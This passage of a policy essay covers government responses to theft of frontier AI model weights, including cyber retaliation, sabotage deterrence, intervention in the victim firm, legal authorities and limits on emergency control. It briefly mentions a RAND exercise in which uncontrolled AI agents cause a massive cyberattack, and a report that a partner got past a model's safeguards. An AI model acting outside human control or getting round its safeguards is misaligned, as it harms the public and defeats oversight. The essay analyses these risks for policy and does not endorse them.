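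An attack can also deprive the government of intelligence. If the NSA is inside the thief's network, it may be able to see whether the model works, who is using it and whether anyone plans to sell it. Wiping the server would probably reveal that access. The legal basis for an attack is also uncertain. International law lets a state take limited countermeasures against another state that has wronged it, but lawyers disagree about whether espionage alone counts as a wrong, and the United States itself spies extensively.

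If the government's hackers already control the staging server, they may be able to do something less drastic than wiping it, for example blocking it from sending large files for a few hours. This would delay the transfer without destroying evidence, and they could reverse it if the server turned out to belong to a hospital. The decision rule would often favour this over wiping the server immediately. The president should be the one to approve it, with someone present who can say what evidence there is that the weights file has not already moved.

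### A fictional theft in February 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which retaliation comes too late. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the weights file from each of some 25 servers, all in less than two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House.

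The president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, China's leading AI company. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a heavily protected site and cut the site's outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent runs the stolen model.

In this story, China began building the protected site months before the theft. A state that plans to steal a model will probably prepare a safe place to keep it. The case for acting quickly rests on the gap between the theft and the isolation of the copy, which might then be no longer than the transfer itself. The story doesn't explain why the attackers achieved so little against the other 60% of China's computing power, which was less well protected. They might at least have slowed some of China's research.

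Isolated computers are not entirely safe either. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant in 2009 and 2010. But its makers prepared for years, and Iran replaced the centrifuges. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this.

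### Sabotage as a standing threat

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a slower use of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

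The threat of retaliation is aimed mainly at huge AI projects still under construction. Satellites can photograph the buildings where companies train frontier models, but a thief can run a stolen model in an ordinary server room. The threat would therefore do little to stop a state from using the stolen model to find software flaws, though it might discourage the state from using it to train something much stronger.

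That version does not require an attack on the first night. A training run lasts for months and stays vulnerable for much of that time, so the government could take weeks to confirm who has the model and what they are doing with it. It could also state its limits privately and see whether the other side respects them. The threat depends more on preparation than on speed, because whoever would carry out the attack must find a way into the data centre in advance.

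The proposal has serious problems. States may disagree about when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. A company could spread its training over many sites, and a damaged run can restart from a saved version. Most worrying, the suspect could mistake sabotage for the start of a war. This risk is greater if the attacker has blamed the wrong country, because an innocent government would see the attack as unprovoked and have no reason to think that changing its behavior would end it.

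### What exercises can tell a government

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) tested how people would advise a president during a massive cyberattack. In four two-hour sessions at RAND, groups of 10 to 16 people played members of the National Security Council. They first had to recommend a response without knowing who was behind the attack. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it.

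The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the government would need AI companies' help to work out who was responsible, and that the country had no detailed plan for an attack like this. If players who suspected China had persuaded a real president to retaliate in the first week, the United States would have attacked the wrong target while the agents continued to spread.

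The exercise is good evidence that intelligent people disagree when they don't know whom to blame, and that they notice plans are missing when they try to use them. It can't be used to estimate how often first guesses are wrong, because the researchers chose the culprit, or to predict how China would react, because all the players were on the American side. Smith and colleagues use the sessions to find questions and gaps, and leave judgments about the best policy until they have many more runs.

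*AI 2027* has a similar limit, because its cyberattacks fail by the writers' choice. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it describes itself as one of many possible futures, much less certain after 2026. It is a useful reminder that the thief may have prepared for retaliation. To find out whether its own hackers could reach a staging server within two hours, a government would learn more from an unannounced night drill against a test server.

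## Taking control of the victim firm

After a serious theft, somebody is likely to propose that the government take over the victim firm, because the White House can always reach the firm's computers but may have no way to reach the thief's. This could mean anything from lending the firm a few engineers to buying out its shareholders.

### Five degrees of intervention

| Measure, mildest first | What it could achieve after a theft | Legal footing in the United States |
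|---|---|---|
| Technical help at the firm's request | More people, and secret intelligence, to find the intruder | The firm's consent |
| Government staff in its security team | A direct line to the agencies and an outside view of what the firm is doing | Consent or a contract |
| Binding security orders | Cut links, keep logs or take a model offline when the firm hesitates | Patchy |
| Temporary control of its network | Lock out an intruder when the firm can't or won't | A warrant for particular machines, but nothing clear for a whole network |
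| Seizure or nationalisation | Replace the leadership and decide what happens to every model | No law that clearly allows it in peacetime |

Government help can start soonest when the firm asks for it, especially if the lawyers have agreed the paperwork in advance. Officials could try to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing private industry, to get the firm replacement servers or security contractors ahead of other customers. The power to prioritize some orders over others is the Act's least controversial.

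In the *AI 2027* scenario, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team after the theft. These officials can't repair systems they have never seen, but they can read classified reports on the spot and tell Washington if the company is playing down the damage. They shouldn't have access to the weights, because each additional person with access increases the insider risk. In Nevo's example of 50 employees who are each 98% likely to be honest, adding 20 equally reliable officials with the same access would cut the chance that everyone stays honest from 36% to 24%.

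Pipeline regulation offers a good precedent for binding orders. In May 2021 criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down a major American fuel pipeline. Three weeks later the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and name someone officials could call at any time. Congress had given the agency power to issue urgent security directives without the usual public consultation. No agency has a similar power over AI developers. A July 2026 bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would help a little. Under the text released by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the model's weights and activity data, and officials must check its compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Those duties would be useful after a theft even if the shutdown was not.

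Temporary control of the network means government technicians hold the administrator accounts for a day or two. The nearest precedent is the court-approved clean-up after the Exchange hack, but running a frontier developer's entire network would be far more ambitious than that operation, which covered only specific malicious files.

### Why seizure can usually wait

Owning the company would give the government control of the original weights, which the company still has, but no more control over the stolen copy than the company had.

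Taking control of the firm could also disrupt the response. The people who know which servers hold the weights, and which alarms are usually false, already work there. Replacing them gives the intruder more time, and if officials leave them in charge, the seizure changes little that night. An intruder can copy out a whole model in a few hours, and the government could easily spend that long drafting the order and finding someone to carry it out. The engineers might also resign, and taking over the company wouldn't let the government make them stay.

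Undoing a seizure would be difficult. Customers and employees who had left might not return, and agencies that had copied the firm's other models might not give them up. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and compensation for a leading AI developer would be enormous.

Bank regulators often seize companies overnight successfully. On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. California's regulator closed it the next day and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in charge, and depositors had access to their money on Monday. But the corporation had a law written for this purpose and had closed hundreds of banks before. It was also stopping a loss still in progress. After a weight theft, disconnecting the affected servers from the network would usually stop any further loss without a takeover of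 the firm.

Officials should therefore compare seizure with the strongest narrower order available, rather than with doing nothing.

### When the firm cannot be left alone

The case for speed is much stronger if the intruder is still inside the network. They may control the administrator accounts, in which case the firm can't trust its own machines, and they could steal more the longer they stay. But the remedy is to disconnect the affected systems, and the firm's own staff can do that fastest. The government can lend clean laptops and people who have dealt with the same intruder elsewhere. If the firm refuses to let them in, a warrant for the affected servers would usually be enough. Taking control of the whole network makes sense only if the firm can no longer run it, and a firm in that position would probably ask for help.

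If the firm has stronger unreleased models, a second theft could do more damage than the first and is still preventable. The government could order the firm to keep the servers that hold its best models disconnected for 72 hours and to re-encrypt the weights. The new key could be split between the firm and an outside custodian so that neither could decrypt the weights alone.

If this interrupted a training run on 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, three idle days would cost about $14.4 million and delay the run. The firm could restart from a saved version, and the government could promise to compensate it if the alarm proved false. Seizure would add little protection and be much harder to remedy.

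The hardest case is when the firm's leaders took part in the theft or refuse to act. If one executive is a suspect, the board can suspend that person and officials can work with a deputy. The attorney general can also ask a judge for an order against anyone violating the Economic Espionage Act, and in an emergency a judge can grant a temporary one within hours. If the whole leadership is implicated, a court might appoint an outsider to run the security operation while the rest of the business continues.

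Leaders who are merely stubborn may have broken no law, and they may honestly think that the officials have misread the technical evidence. No existing law clearly lets an official order an AI developer to disconnect a server because its security is poor. A narrow power to issue short security orders would fill this gap.

### What American law allows

On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman feared that a stoppage would deprive troops fighting in Korea of weapons. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that the president had no power to seize the mills without authority from Congress.

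The Defense Production Act had a power to requisition property at the time. The government told the court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Officials might make a very similar argument after a weight theft, but it didn't persuade the majority. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953.

Later courts have found Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion especially useful. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a presidential seizure power for labour disputes in 1947. Seizing an AI firm might fall in the uncertain middle category, where a government lawyer could at least argue for it, but Youngstown would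 be a serious obstacle.

The surviving parts of the Defense Production Act are broad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that they let the president put government orders first, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". A lawyer could argue that a data centre is a facility, but deciding who gets its capacity is different from taking over the company. The government has also made little use of the allocation power since the Korean War, and Rozenshtein expects courts to be sceptical of vast claims based on ambiguous wording. A company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

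The Defense Production Act's last extension before October 2026 ran only to September of that year. On 8 October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million under the act, but that money came from the part that funds production, not the part that compels companies. An official relying on the compulsory powers would first need to check that they were still in force.

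The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a worse fit for seizure. Once a president has declared an emergency, it lets them block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Since 2001 it has also let the president confiscate some foreign attackers' property during armed hostilities or after an attack. These powers could help against the thief, but they don't authorise the government to take over an American company that the thief robbed.

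The closest thing to a seizure power is in a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that is still in force. Under it, the president can order goods for the armed forces from a factory and take possession of the factory if the owner refuses to supply them. Another law allows something similar when war is under way or imminent. Nobody has tested whether model weights count as goods under these laws. Even if they do, a developer that refuses a security request hasn't refused to fill a military order. Neither law clearly permits the government to seize an AI developer because its weights were stolen.

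### The Pentagon's threat in February 2026

In 2026 the US government twice used or threatened emergency-style powers against Anthropic. Neither dispute involved stolen weights.

The first concerned the Pentagon's contract for Claude, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to label the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic's technology as essential to defence and the second as a danger.

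Anthropic refused. Lawfare reported that by the deadline the administration had apparently dropped the production-act threat and chosen the risk label and a government-wide ban instead. Hegseth made the formal finding on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

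Judges have disagreed about whether security was the real reason. A federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, not a response to a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority called the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

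The threat to use the Defense Production Act is weak evidence about seizure, because the government never carried it out. Rozenshtein notes that a threat doesn't have to survive in court if it frightens a company into agreeing. This company didn't agree, although other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### The letter that took two models offline

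At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter telling it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. The former White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. After two weeks of talks, the government let Anthropic release Mythos to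 certain trusted partners, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the remaining restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

This episode is evidence that a government can act fast enough without seizing the company. One letter changed what a leading developer did on a Friday evening, and the company kept its owners, managers and engineers. The episode also suggests that leaders who turn down an informal request may still obey a formal order they dislike. It is only one example, though, and a company complicit in a theft might behave differently.

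Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain", mainly because someone who sends a model questions never receives the weights. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries but applied to foreigners from every country.

An order about stolen weights would have a stronger legal basis, since Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law. Commerce could, for example, require a firm to get a licence before moving weights abroad. But export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so a carelessly worded letter could lock out some of the engineers trying to remove the intruder. Officials should have a version ready that exempts named staff.

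### Would military-grade security have to start that night?

Some people want much more government control of AI developers, and their reasons deserve consideration. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that leading laboratories are strategic targets but operate like ordinary technology companies. Rival intelligence services are patient and well funded, and a private company can't be expected to match them. Arnold cites a report by the security consultancy Gladstone AI describing attacks that cost less than $20,000 and could paralyse a data centre.

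Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated but require developers of the most dangerous ones to have government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff and a classification system that treated the models as state secrets. Arnold says a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project "may not be necessary". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024, recommending a programme of that kind to develop AI with broadly human-level abilities.

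These proposals don't depend on acting within hours. Arnold's premise is that secure data centres take years to build. That is a strong reason to start early, but it does little to justify seizing a company overnight, because the government would then own the same vulnerable buildings.

A theft may create a brief chance to pass laws that Congress would otherwise ignore, but that chance lasts for weeks or months rather than hours. Congress moved quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet it still took ten weeks to pass a law putting the federal government in charge of airport security screening, and the new agency had another year to replace private screeners at most airports.

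Other arguments about government ownership have nothing to do with theft. Voters may well want to settle them, but can't do so in the hours after weights are stolen. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for nationalising AI companies to take a dangerous technology away from "oligarchs". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacks the Trump administration for taking ownership stakes in private companies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes political control of AI and observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for such control.

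### How a theft could become a pretext

A government that wants a powerful model for its own purposes could find a theft very convenient. It might happen like this:

1. Officials announce that a foreign state has stolen, or is about to steal, a model's weights. The evidence is secret.
2. They take custody of the remaining copies to protect them.
3. Custody gives them the ability to run the model, and further training removes its refusals.
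4. They use it to watch opponents, break into their computers or flood the public with propaganda.
5. They keep control because the emergency isn't over.

Even if the theft is real, officials might sincerely take the model to protect it and then find other uses for it. A weight theft makes the shift to other uses particularly easy because nobody can prove that every stolen copy is gone, so a government can always say that the danger continues.

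The February dispute shows why this is plausible. The Pentagon wanted a model without the company's limits on surveillance and weapons, and had to negotiate for it. With custody of the weights, it wouldn't have needed the company's agreement. That doesn't prove any official would invent a theft, and the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's reasons as genuine. But two courts disagreed about the motives behind a security decision whose basic facts are public, and a decision based on secret evidence would be even harder to judge.

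The administration's other AI policies also leave officials plenty of discretion. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the June executive order for trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. As of October, the government still hadn't published its framework for frontier models, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

### Limits on emergency control

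Congress could allow short security orders and still make this kind of abuse much harder. The simplest safeguard is to require written grounds that name the systems the order covers, describe the evidence and explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. A judge can read any classified part. Requiring only that the order be in writing isn't enough, since the June letter was written but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern.

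An expiry date on emergency control matters more after a weight theft than in most emergencies, because the danger has no natural end. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it even though the hostages came home in January 1981. The Transportation Security Administration's urgent directives are a better model, because they lapse after 90 days unless a separate board ratifies them. A first limit of 72 hours would be more suitable for control of a company's network. Anyone seeking an extension should have to show that the intruder is still present, not merely that stolen copies may exist.

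*Court review* works only if it is fast. The Supreme Court took 55 days to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Washington appeals court ruled on the Pentagon's designation almost seven months after Hegseth made it. The June restrictions ended within 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether they were legal.

Since 2016, American trade-secret law has had a quicker procedure, under which a judge can order the surprise seizure of stolen secrets from a suspected thief, but only if an ordinary order would fail. The judge must hold a hearing within seven days, and anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can claim damages. An AI developer whose weights have been stolen should get at least as much protection as this law gives a suspected thief.

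Notifying Congress is useful but is a weak safeguard by itself. Truman told Congress about the steel seizure the next day, and Congress did nothing. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to end a declared emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A better rule would end the government's control of the firm automatically after, say, 30 days unless Congress votes to continue it. Members of both parties should get the evidence, including anything that casts doubt on whether the theft happened.

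The most important safeguard is a ban on using the model for other purposes. Officials who are there to remove an intruder don't need to run the model, retrain it or copy it. If they want to use it to find software flaws, they can ask for that separately and sign a contract.

Such a ban would be hard to enforce once officials had the weights, because they could run a copy on a secret network without anyone outside noticing. It is better to prevent them from ever having a usable copy. Under the split-key arrangement, the second part of the key should go to a court-appointed custodian, not to an intelligence agency, and the custodian should record every request to use it. The firm could then keep its stronger models locked without handing them to the government.
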